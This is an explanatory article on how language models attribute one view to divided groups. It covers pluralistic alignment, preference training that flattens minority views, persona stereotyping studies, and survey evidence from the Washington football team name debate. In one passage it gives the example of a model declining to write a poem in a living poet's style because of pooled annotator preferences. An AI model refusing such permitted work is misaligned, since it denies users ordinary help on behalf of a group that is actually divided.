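# How AI systems can represent divided groups without inventing a consensus

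## False consensus and what it means to represent a group

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often have to represent groups of people, such as artists, patients, tenants, or the residents of a city. For example, a user might ask a model whether artists would mind having their style copied, and the model might answer that artists feel copying takes something from them without permission. Some artists do feel that, but the answer leaves out those who enjoy being imitated, those who learned by copying and see nothing wrong with it, and those who would agree for a fee.

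False consensus about a group means attributing one shared preference to it when its members disagree. The group is usually a stakeholder group, meaning people whom someone treats as a unit because a decision affects them in a similar way, though they may still want different outcomes. Within-group disagreement is the spread of views among the members of one group, which differs from the gap between the averages of two groups. A model could be right that artists object to style copying more often than software engineers do, and still wrongly attribute that objection to artists as a whole.

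No exact threshold separates a fair generalisation from a false consensus. A speaker can say "artists object" while allowing for exceptions, and nobody would complain if 98 percent of artists objected. But if only 60 percent did, a reader who took the sentence to mean all artists would be wrong about two in five.

### Other meanings of the phrase, and real agreement

Psychologists use a similar term, the "false consensus effect", for a different idea, which Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári's textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect* defines as a bias in which people overestimate how far others share their own beliefs, preferences and behaviour. The term goes back to *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), in which Ross, Greene and House asked students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board and then to estimate how many of their peers would agree to do it. Students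 who agreed gave higher estimates than students who refused. Ross, Greene and House stressed that the effect is relative. A man who walks a tightrope between two skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he finds his choice less odd than other people do.

The psychological false consensus effect requires an observer who has made a choice of their own and whose estimate of what others would choose leans towards it. A model with no stake in style copying can still report that artists all agree about it, and the view it attributes to them may be the opposite of the user's or the developer's. The first error can also contribute to the second. An illustrator who hates being copied may overestimate how many colleagues agree with her and speak for the profession on that basis, and a model may then learn what "artists" think from what she wrote.

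*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "false consensus" in a newer sense, for several AI agents that work on one task and reinforce each other's wrong conclusion. Those agents do agree but are mistaken, whereas a false consensus about artists is an agreement that never existed.

When a group really does agree, a faithful model has to report that agreement. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that answers concentrated on one option may be appropriate when the people concerned strongly agree. The opposite mistake to inventing a consensus is false balance, which Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, list among the risks of presenting many views at once. If nearly every tenant in a building wants the heating repaired, a model that says "tenants hold a range of views on the heating"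 is inventing a disagreement. A model taught to hedge every statement about every group would avoid false consensus but make this mistake instead.

### Opinions, preferences and interests

Much false agreement comes from confusing people's opinions, preferences and interests. An opinion is a judgment about what is true or right, such as "nobody owns a style". A preference is what someone would choose among the available options, as in "I would rather my paintings stayed out of the training data." An interest is whatever makes a person better or worse off, whether or not she has noticed it or said so. Examples include income, reputation and a say in how others use her work.

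A person's view of whether a practice is acceptable can differ from what they want or choose for themselves. A painter may believe that copying a style is legitimate, since every painter learned that way, and still prefer that a company not use her work. Another may think the practice wrong but license his catalogue because he needs the money. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic intends its model Claude to behave, makes a related distinction between an individual user's immediate desires (what the user asks for), the final goals behind the request, and the user's long-term wellbeing. Someone who asks for help with one bug wants that bug fixed, probably also wants the whole program to work, and may be under severe stress about keeping a job.

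Members of a group can share an interest while disagreeing about what should follow from it. Artists, for example, may share an interest in being asked before someone copies their work. An artist who would say yes and one who would say no both benefit from being asked, because each can give her own answer. "Artists benefit from being asked" may then be close to true even where "artists do not want to be copied" is false. A system that acts on the shared interest can ask first without having to decide which artists are right.

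That reasoning has limits. Someone has to check that the group really shares the interest, since an artist who has released all her work for free use may find the requests a nuisance. A shared interest also doesn't establish a shared preference. Copying may well cost artists income, but some will value the exposure or the tools more than the lost fees, and so may not oppose it.

### Four ways of representing a group

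Answering the artist question means describing a group's views, and a false consensus first misleads whoever acts on the answer. A game studio told that artists object may never approach the illustrators who would gladly have taken the commission, while a studio told that artists don't mind may go ahead and copy some who do. An AI system that repeats the mistake to many people does more harm than one person making a careless remark. Askell and colleagues observe that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them all in one direction could have an outsized effect on society, and they warn against homogenizing views.

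A model can also *speak as a member* of a group, as when a novelist has it play an illustrator or a researcher has it fill in a draft questionnaire as a hundred different illustrators. One character may hold one view, just as a real person does, so a false consensus shows only across replies, when all hundred illustrators think alike. Sorensen and colleagues warn that defining a perspective too broadly risks stereotyping people or "flattening" the nuances of their views. If the simulated illustrators all agree on a question that divides real ones, it looks settled, and the researcher may drop it from the survey before any real illustrator sees it.

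The problem is different when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, has to *weigh a group's interests* in a decision. For example, an agent assembling an image collection for a client may have to decide whether to include work by living painters, who take no part in the conversation. Askell and colleagues distinguish "principals", on whose behalf Claude acts and whose instructions it should give weight to, from people whose interests it should give weight to, such as third parties. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, describe such people as indirect stakeholders. Their examples for a doctor using a model to take clinical notes include patients, their families, insurers and hospital administrators. They offer no fixed rule for deciding whom to put first. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026),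 in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, use the term "legitimate stakeholders" for groups when the system's decision materially affects their welfare, rights, institutional role, domain authority or accountability obligations.

A false consensus is most directly harmful in these decisions because the agent acts on it. Nobody present can object if the agent assumes that all painters consent and uses the work of some who would have refused, or assumes that they all refuse and excludes some who wanted to be in the collection.

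Finally, a model represents people by *training on their pooled preferences*. Ziems and colleagues note that the judgments of data annotators, the workers who rank a model's answers, become the "human preferences" that guide it, while clients and project managers often decide which values come first. There may be few artists in any of these groups. If the pooled judgments favour one stance on style copying, that stance can affect even replies that make no claim about artists. For instance, the model may decline to write a poem in the manner of a living poet, and the user has no way of telling that the people in whose name it refused are divided on the issue.

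### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for designing AI systems that preserve human disagreement instead of reducing it to one target. Sorensen and colleagues divide this aim into Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented city, 50 percent of people want a broad expansion, 30 percent want expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep current access.

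*Overton pluralism* means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model asked about the streets would set out all three positions. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. It is difficult to decide where reasonable answers end. If the limit is too loose, a fringe position gets the same space as the majority's. One remedy is to state how much support each position has.

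*Steerable pluralism* means following one specified view faithfully. In this example, the user might add the condition that the city should put access for people with limited mobility first, and the model would then reason from that priority. Any change in the answer has to be the one the condition requires. An ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a hard question, but members of a population may still disagree, as Sorensen and colleagues note. "Answer as someone who thinks every use of a work needs consent" names a view, but a model that treats "Answer as an artist" the same way assumes a consensus among artists.

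*Distributional pluralism* means matching how common each view is. In symbols, the model's probability of giving answer y to question x should come close to the share of people in the reference group g who would give it:

P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_human(y | x, g)

If someone asked such a model the streets question a hundred times, about fifty answers would favour broad expansion, thirty exemptions and twenty no change. This works well for a simulated survey but poorly for a single user, who asks once and sees only one of the three positions. The answer she gets has to include the share holding each position. The goal also assumes that someone has chosen the population and has data on it, and a model that meets it would reproduce harmful opinions as often as people hold them.

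A model can predict a population's overall opinion correctly while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50 percent overall, but its estimate for each group is off by 60 percentage points. Checking each group separately would expose the error, but finer divisions leave fewer respondents in each group, so the estimates become less certain. The groups don't have to be demographic. Polis, an online tool for large discussions, groups participants by how they vote.

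The three goals concern how a model represents a disagreement, but they don't produce a decision. An agent that must either include a painting or leave it out still has to combine the preferences somehow.

### How models learn from people

Most developers start from a model that has learned to predict text and then apply *preference training*, often in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by giving each answer a single number, its reward r. According to Bao and colleagues, most implementations use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal rewards give 50 percent, and the chance rises with the gap. The developers then train the language model to give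 answers that earn higher rewards. Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators prefer an answer that condemns style copying and 40 prefer one that defends it. The best-fitting gap is ln(60/40), about 0.41. A hundred annotators who all wavered, each picking the condemnation six times in ten, would produce the same gap, so the gap doesn't show whether the group is divided or its members are each unsure. Since the condemnation scores higher, training pushes the model towards it for every user. Sorensen and colleagues describe this as fitting the "average" preference and treating human variation as noise. Some developers also discard examples on which annotators disagree, which, Bao and colleagues argue, teaches models to "imitate consensus where no consensus exists".

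In *constitutional training*, much of the guidance comes from a constitution, a written set of principles that developers use to train a model and judge its answers. Anthropic has used this method since 2023, according to *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Claude uses the document to produce many kinds of training data, including conversations to which a principle might apply, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses, which can serve the same purpose as annotators' choices in preference training. The earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles, while the 2026 version explains the reasons behind them so that the model can apply them to situations nobody foresaw. OpenAI uses a comparable document, the Model Spec, to train and evaluate its models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that models often work where there is no one morally correct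 answer that everyone can accept. Writing principles down lets outsiders read and dispute them, but it also gives the people who draft them a great deal of influence over whose disagreements count. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, but the model can do this only if it notices that consensus is lacking. If it has already learned "artists object" as a plain fact about artists, it can follow the instruction as written and still give the user only one view.

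## How language models come to attribute one view to a whole group

When a model's output wrongly presents artists as a whole as objecting to style copying, the error may come from the model's training text, its associations with the word "artist", or later training that narrowed its answers. Researchers have measured the last two causes much better than the first. Many people now want to use language models in place of human survey respondents, and others have tested how well that works.

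### Who writes the training text

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web, where a small share of users write most of the words. *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?* (2016) found that fewer than 7 percent of users produced more than half of the content in a sample of Facebook users from New Orleans and a larger sample from Twitter. Political writing is even more lopsided. Courthouse News reported that the Pew Research Center calculated in 2019 that 6 percent of Twitter users wrote 73 percent of the tweets about national politics.

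Other common sources are also skewed. Relatively few people write most of Wikipedia, according to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), and OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on pages linked from popular posts on Reddit, whose users were mostly male, younger and liberal-leaning. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, over-represents younger English speakers in developed countries, as *What's in the Box?* (2021) notes.

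People with strong opinions have more reason to publish them, so frequent writers tend to hold a different mix of views from everyone else. Tech Policy Press' *What a new study reveals about the production-consumption gap on social media* warns that researchers who look only at what people post can get a skewed picture of public opinion. An illustrator who campaigns against AI training may write hundreds of posts about it, while a colleague who doesn't mind never brings the subject up. A model trained on both people's writing would have hundreds of examples of the objection in its data, but nothing to show that the colleague doesn't share it.

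Much of the text about a group also comes from people outside it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, point out that web text rarely records who wrote it. A painter describing her week may never mention that she is a painter, while a journalist covering a copyright dispute may use the word "artists" repeatedly. A model therefore learns what to associate with "artists" partly from people who aren't artists.

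### What a group label brings out

Wang and colleagues tested whether this shows in a model's answers. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States across 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Members of each group answered open-ended questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as if they belonged to it. One question was about what it is like to have that identity in American society, and others were about political issues such as immigration. The researchers then told four models to answer as a member of each group, and collected 100 answers per group from each model. The models, all from 2023, were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B.

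The study used six measures to check whether a model's answers were closer to group members' own answers or to outsiders' imitations of them. The measures compared wording, meaning, or answers coded on a five-point scale. With four models, there were 24 comparisons per group on the question about living with an identity. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, with 48 comparisons per group, they were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said it could not fully see the pictures of crowds at the border, which sounds like a sighted person's guess at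 how blindness affects politics.

The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic. Wang and colleagues suspect that it is strongest for groups that outsiders comment on more often than members do. They included no occupations, so we can only guess whether artists are such a group. The 2025 and 2026 studies below tested newer models for stereotyping and loss of diversity but did not repeat the comparison with outsiders' imitations.

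A label can also mislead because it predicts little about what a person thinks. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) examined ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The available facts about the raters, such as age, gender and sometimes attitudes, explained at most 10.6 percent of the variation in their ratings. Similar facts, including political attitudes and behaviour, explained about 72 percent of the variation in a 2012 survey on the American presidential vote. Adding such facts to a model's prompt improved its predictions roughly in line with how much the facts explained among real people, so the improvement was very small for most of the rating tasks.

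Models nonetheless answer as if labels decided most opinions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on questions from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and the World Values Survey, from which they used 63 countries. They measured how far group membership determines answers with a statistic called eta squared:

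η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

The share of variation in answers explained by group membership is 0 percent if knowing the group doesn't help predict the answer and 100 percent if the group fully determines it. Among real Americans, political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, but in the models' answers they explained 60 to 69 percent. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent among real Americans and up to 67 percent in the models' answers. The more capable models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

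These exaggerated differences may also be in the wrong direction. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated Korean citizens with a human survey. Where the survey showed one demographic group favouring a position more than another, the simulated citizens matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51, with ten ties. On six of the eight questions, at least one simulated group was near 0 or 100 percent agreement, although the real groups were much more divided.

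Adding information to the prompt doesn't always displace the stereotype. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave simulated Republicans and Democrats briefing material and then asked them about the parties. GPT-5.1 went in the opposite direction from real people on questions about the opposing party, while Gemini did so on questions about the persona's own party. The study attributes both errors to stored partisan attitudes that override the briefing, though each model has a different stereotype.

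### How minority answers disappear

Wang and colleagues also measured how much the answers within each group varied. They counted unusual phrases, used two methods to calculate how far apart the answers were in meaning, and counted how many points of the five-point scale the 100 answers covered. All four models gave less varied answers than real members did, on every question and nearly every measure. Answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five points. When asked to speak as non-binary people, the models often described the difficulty of having others ignore their pronouns, whereas one human participant said that either "he" or "they" was fine.

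Their explanation is that training rewards a model for producing the more likely text. That needs a qualification, because learning to predict text does not by itself eliminate a minority view. Suppose 60 percent of artists' statements in the training data object to copying and 40 percent do not, and let q be the probability that the model gives to an objection. The average training penalty is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

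which is lowest at q = 0.6. A perfectly trained predictor would therefore keep the 40 percent. The minority vanishes if the system always outputs its most probable answer, since 60 to 40 then becomes 100 to 0. It also vanishes if later training pushes q towards 1.

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) found that much of the loss of variety in models' answers happens after they have learned to predict text. Ziaei gave models short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from twelve countries, had them predict each person's answers, and divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions vary as much as the real answers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.22 when it had learned only to predict text, so its answers were too varied. After supervised instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good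 responses, the ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. Preference training, which can suppress minority views in other ways, raised the ratio slightly to 0.64. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.60, GPT-5.4-mini 0.65 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.87.

A model that must name one answer per person will lose some spread, because a short description doesn't settle what someone thinks. Even an ideal forecaster's answers would vary less than real people's if it always named the likeliest one. But if a model's probabilities were right, drawing answers at random in proportion to them would restore the variety. Ziaei tried this by raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 1 in two models with extra training on survey data. In the larger one, a version of the open model Tulu 3, only 3.7 percent of predictions changed, and the ratio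 went from 0.50 to 0.51. Wang and colleagues had also raised GPT-4's temperature, and its text became incoherent before its answers were as diverse in meaning as people's.

Raising the sampling temperature can do little to vary a model's answers when the model is almost certain of one. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.3-70B gave more than 99.9 percent probability to a single survey option in 88 percent of cases. The model was good at identifying the majority opinion, but it responded as if nearly everyone held it.

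Accuracy scores make it hard to notice when a model attributes one view to a whole group. In Ziaei's data, always giving the most common answer to each question was right 52.6 percent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Giving the most common answer for each country was right 63.2 percent of the time, more often than any model, even though it assumes complete agreement within every country. (This method had an advantage because it used the test answers.) A developer choosing a model by accuracy would pick the Tulu version trained on survey data, which was right 57.9 percent of the time. It kept 70 to 87 percent of the spread in human answers for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries but only 11 percent for Nigeria, so it presents Nigerians as nearly unanimous.

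A model can both exaggerate the role of identity and flatten groups, so that simulated artists differ too much from engineers and too little from one another. Chen and colleagues argue that models do the first rather than the second. Suppose that in a real population, differences between groups contribute 1 unit of variance and differences within them contribute 9, so group membership explains 10 percent of the variance (η²). If a model doubles the gaps between groups and halves the spread within each, those contributions become 4 and 2.25, and η² rises to 4 / 6.25, or 64 percent. Chen and colleagues found gaps two to four times too large, and Ziaei found roughly half the spread missing in several models.

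Asking a second model is a weak check on the first one's answer. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews studies in which repeated answers from one model converge on the same ideas, as do answers from models that different developers trained independently. It also cites evidence that models write more uniformly about minority identities.

### When a summary drops the exceptions

A false consensus can also arise from accurate material. A model might read that some illustrators object to style copying, mostly when the client could have hired them, and that others don't care. When asked to summarize this in one sentence, it may write "Illustrators object to style copying." If someone publishes that summary, a later model may learn from it without seeing the exceptions.

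This account is plausible, but the survey experiments don't test it, because they measure answers to questions, not summaries of documents. There is also some evidence that models don't always compress a dispute into one view. Dhingra notes that current models tend to combine several perspectives within a single answer, but that their answers vary less from one to the next. A user may therefore see that illustrators disagree but still not learn whether the objectors are most of the profession or a few people.

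### Which prompts reduce stereotyping

A persona prompt tells a model whom to speak as, and small changes in its wording can alter the response. Lutz and colleagues reviewed 47 papers and identified nine common formats, which combine three ways of assigning the role with three ways of conveying identity. A prompt can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask it to think of such a person, or present an interview in which the person has already stated her gender and ethnicity. It can convey identity through a plain description, survey-style categories, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". The researchers tested all nine formats on five open models, using 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender.

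Names and the interview format worked best for self-descriptions. With either, all five models used fewer of the words that set a group apart from White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for those who were not White. Most models also gave more varied answers. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that names such as "Darnell Pierre" often brought answers closer to those of real Black men and women than an explicit label did. This fits their view that web text links authors to names more often than to group labels.

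The improvement on survey questions was smaller. Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between simulated and real answer distributions, where 0 is a perfect match and random answers scored 0.25. In the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the interview format reduced the average distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the identity, but the distance stayed at 0.14 when the prompt used a name instead. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than random answers. Names can also suggest something unintended. One model portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a surname meant to indicate a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

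### Digital twins

If a label gives too little information about a person, an obvious remedy is to add more. A digital twin is a language model that imitates a particular person using information about them, such as their earlier survey answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on demographics, personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes.

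Accuracy was 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, personas with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Hundreds of extra answers per person therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. They helped the model tell people apart only a little. The correlation between twins and their humans, across people, averaged 0.20, against 0.145 for the demographic personas. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to that of a demographic persona than to that of the person it imitated.

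These results used GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tested other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and performance remained modest at best. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics. They also viewed technology more favourably than the people they simulated, for example by accepting hiring by algorithm more readily, which would be a serious problem for anyone asking simulated artists about AI.

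Earlier work had been more encouraging. According to Ziaei, Park and colleagues (2024) built agents from two-hour interviews, and these matched participants' General Social Survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Interviews may be better material than questionnaires. But Peng and colleagues point out that the interview data are not public, so others cannot check how much participants had already revealed about their survey answers in the interviews. The two teams also calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues compared answers across questions for each person, and a model can do well on that measure by giving answers that are popular in general. Finding out which artists object requires comparing answers across people, and the twins did poorly on that comparison.

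### Do models overestimate agreement with themselves?

Another source of error might be the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their choice. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) tested models for it in *People will agree what I think*, using four stories from Ross, Greene and House's 1977 research. They had each model play 40 student characters, told it which option each character had chosen, and then asked how many other people would agree. The table shows the gap in percentage points between the estimates of characters who had chosen an option and those who had rejected it, next to the 1977 figures for people.

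| Choice in the story | People, 1977 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 2 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a term paper alone or in a group | 21.5 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 |
| Sign or refuse at a supermarket | 18.3 | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| Pay or contest a traffic fine | 20.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Vote for or against space research | 17.2 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 |

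The effect was usually weaker in the models than in people. Averaged over the stories, the models' gaps were about 8 to 14 points, compared with 19 for people, but they varied a great deal between stories. Giving the model an argument for the other option often reduced or reversed the effect. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped in some cases, cutting GPT-4's gap on the space research story from 20.0 to 0.3. But a method that made GPT-4 reconsider its reasoning raised its gap on the supermarket story from 8.3 to 24.5. These models are now old, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

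Choi and colleagues assigned the characters' choices because, when the characters could choose freely, all 40 picked the same option in 12 of the 16 pairings of model and story. The researchers had set the temperature to zero, which encourages uniformity, but anyone who used these characters as a sample of students would have found a consensus on most of the questions.

### Where simulated respondents help

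Chen and colleagues note that a survey that takes months and costs thousands of dollars can be run on simulated respondents in minutes for very little money. Researchers can also try out draft questions before paying for a sample, or explore a distressing scenario without exposing anyone to it. Wang and colleagues criticize simulated respondents but accept that such uses may be justified when they supplement human participants.

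A model may also estimate fairly well how a population divides, even when the individuals it simulates do not divide that way. Chen and colleagues scored the difference between simulated and real answer distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. When they asked a model for one answer per person, it scored between 0.056 and 0.090 on the American questions. When they asked it for the probability of every option, the score improved to between 0.011 and 0.023. Both methods still exaggerated the gaps between groups.

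Some evidence also supports using models to predict experiments. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which models forecast the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. In a Korean study of instant noodle purchases under 12 promotions, *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models reproduced the pattern of preferences across promotions reasonably well, but failed to capture how much the quantities varied between shoppers or how often someone bought an unusually large number.

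The evidence is much weaker for decisions that depend on who holds which view. Chen and colleagues asked models which segment of a population was most inclined to a given attitude, as a marketing team might. The models chose the wrong segment in 50 to 72 percent of cases. On the World Values Survey questions, the models also showed large divisions between segments in up to 41 percent of cases where real people had almost none. Kim and Lee (2023), as summarised by Ziaei, found that a model trained on survey data could fill in opinions for years when nobody had asked a question, but did less well on questions that nobody had ever asked. Disputes over new technology often raise such questions.

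One compromise is to let a model answer only when it is confident and to ask the person otherwise. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), digital twins were more than 75 percent confident on 1,933 of 3,784 answers, so this approach would spare people about half of the questions. Those confident answers differed from the person's own by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. The method took confidence from the probability that the model assigned to its answer, so it would offer little protection with a model like Llama-3.3-70B, which was almost certain nearly every time.

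## Choosing whose word to take: surveys, advocates and members

Simulated artists give a poor picture of how real artists are divided, so anyone who needs to know has to ask people or rely on someone who has. Surveys reach members who never speak up, but they can miss many people. Advocates are people and organisations that claim to speak for a group, with or without a mandate from its members. They know the issues well but may leave out members who disagree with them. Survey-versus-advocate bias is the error of taking either a poll or a spokesperson as the voice of the whole group, when each misses different members.

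### Where the group ends

Most sources come with a definition of who belongs to the group. A union's poll covers people who pay dues, and a website's poll covers people with accounts. Anyone who uses such a source adopts its definition, often without noticing.

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people call themselves artists. Of these, 200 are professionals who earn most of their income from art, and 50 of the professionals pay dues to an association. Among all 1,000, 450 (45 percent) object to style copying, including 140 of the professionals (70 percent) and 45 of the dues-payers (90 percent). A model could write "most artists object" or "most artists don't object" and cite a correct figure either way.

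One could also count only the people whom copying affects most, such as artists whose names users type into image generators. They have more at stake than people who paint at weekends, and their views could be lost in a survey of everyone. But if "affected" comes to mean "harmed", the group will exclude artists who gained commissions or admirers from being imitated, and those who remain will object almost by definition. It's safer to include everyone whose style people copy, whether they gained or lost by it.

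The best guide to who belongs in a group is the decision being made. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) answers the common objection that nobody can say why some groups deserve representation and left-handed people don't. She replies that left-handers do deserve a hearing when their perspective is relevant, for instance in the design of surgical instruments, and when their interests conflict with other people's. By the same reasoning, a company deciding whether users may request a living artist's style should hear from artists with a recognisable style, paid or unpaid. A union negotiating fees mainly needs to know what professionals want.

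Even with official categories, someone has to choose who counts as a member of a group. According to census figures in the blog post *Native American attitudes towards the name of some football team* (2020), 2.7 million Americans identified solely as Native American, and another 2.9 million as Native American together with some other group. Including the second group would more than double the population counted as Native American.

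### The polls about a football team's name

Washington's professional football team was called the Redskins until 2020. The National Congress of American Indians and other Native organisations opposed the name, but for years the best-known polls suggested that few Native Americans minded it.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Most Indians Say Name of Washington "Redskins" Is Acceptable* (2004) reported the answers of 768 people who identified themselves as Indians or Native Americans, out of 65,047 adults telephoned over almost a year. After naming the team, the interviewers asked, "do you find that name offensive, or doesn't it bother you?" The Washington Post (2016) asked a random national sample of 504 Native American adults the same question by telephone and got matching results. The newspaper surveyed another 500 people online in 2019, according to the television station WUSA9. In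 *Unpacking the Mascot Debate*, Fryberg, Eason and colleagues (2020) asked 1,021 Native Americans online to rate their agreement with a series of statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Survey | People | Offended by the name | Not offended or not bothered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, 2003–04 | 768 | 9% | 90% |
| Telephone, 2015–16 | 504 | 9% | 90% |
| Online, 2019 | 500 | not reported | 68% |
| Online, 2020 | 1,021 | 49% | 38% (another 13% undecided or indifferent) |

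The 2020 result also depended on who was counted. *Study* (Woodfork, 2020), a news report on the findings, says that 52 percent of people with tribal affiliations were offended, as were 60 percent of young people and 67 percent of those heavily involved in Native or tribal cultures. Tribal membership made little difference in 2016 either. In an exchange that the journalist Jacqueline Keeler (2016) published, the Post's polling staff reported similar answers from people who were enrolled in a tribe and people who were not. Taking part in the culture seems to matter much more. Cultural Survival quotes Eason as saying that the people who identify most with being Native American, such as tribal leaders, are the most likely to take offence. This may partly explain why the organisations and the telephone polls differ, since leaders tend to come from the part of the group that minds most.

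It is harder to explain why the figure went from 9 to 49 percent. As *Native American attitudes towards the name of some football team* points out, the two surveys differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. Fryberg thinks people avoid telling a stranger on the telephone that they are offended, and that a choice between "offensive" and "doesn't bother you" hides milder objections. The blog post puts more weight on who took part. The 2020 participants were younger and better educated than the Post's, and the researchers apparently did not adjust the results to match the population.

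The 2004 figures allow a rough check on that second explanation. Thirteen percent of college graduates found the name offensive then, against 6 percent of people with a high school education or less, and the gap between people under and over 45 was only two points. Even in a sample of only graduates, the share offended would have been far below 49 percent. Age and education therefore can't account for much of the change unless these gaps had grown a lot since 2004. Fewer people were untroubled in the Post's online survey than in its telephone poll, which suggests that the method mattered, although the newspaper warned against comparing the two numbers.

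Both sides stretched the evidence. Daniel Snyder, the team's owner, told fans that Annenberg had polled "nearly 1,000" people, but it had polled 768 (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *'Redskins' question in 2004 Annenberg study cited anew in controversy*, 2013). Change the Mascot (2020), a campaign against the name, announced that "at least half" of Native Americans were offended, based on the 49 percent figure, and called the earlier studies less rigorous. The Post responded to such criticism in Washingtonian (2020), saying that its 2016 poll was still the most recent with a random national sample.

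The campaign also had an argument that didn't depend on numbers. *Washington Post conducts poll on Native views of racist mascot* (2016) reported that the campaign's leaders took the 90 percent as a sign of Native resilience, and said that this gave the football league no right to profit from a slur. Amanda Blackhorse, a Diné activist, told ICT that Native people don't all think the same and that those damaged by mascots are "the people of concern". Someone can accept every figure in the table and still agree with her, because her claim is about interests. Keeler cites a Stanford study in which Native Americans who said they were fine with mascots lost more self-esteem after seeing them than those who objected. If that is right, a poll of opinions is a poor measure of harm. The harm would be a good reason to drop the name, but it wouldn't make "Native Americans find the name offensive" an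 accurate report of what they think.

### What surveys count and what they miss

A good survey gives a person who never writes a post or attends a meeting the same weight as a campaigner. Adam Clymer, who directed the political side of the 2004 survey, recalled that people made claims every year about what Indians thought of the team's name, and that he finally had a survey large enough to check. The Post's polling staff gave Keeler a similar defence, arguing that when activists say a group is offended and the claim is central to a public debate, a news organisation may reasonably test how widely the group shares that feeling.

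This works only if the survey reaches the quiet members. Pollsters can select only people on the list or set of telephone numbers they draw from, called the sampling frame. Annenberg's interviewers called nobody in Alaska or Hawaii. The Post acknowledged that many people on reservations have no landline, but it also called mobile phones and told Keeler that telephones reach 95 percent of the population.

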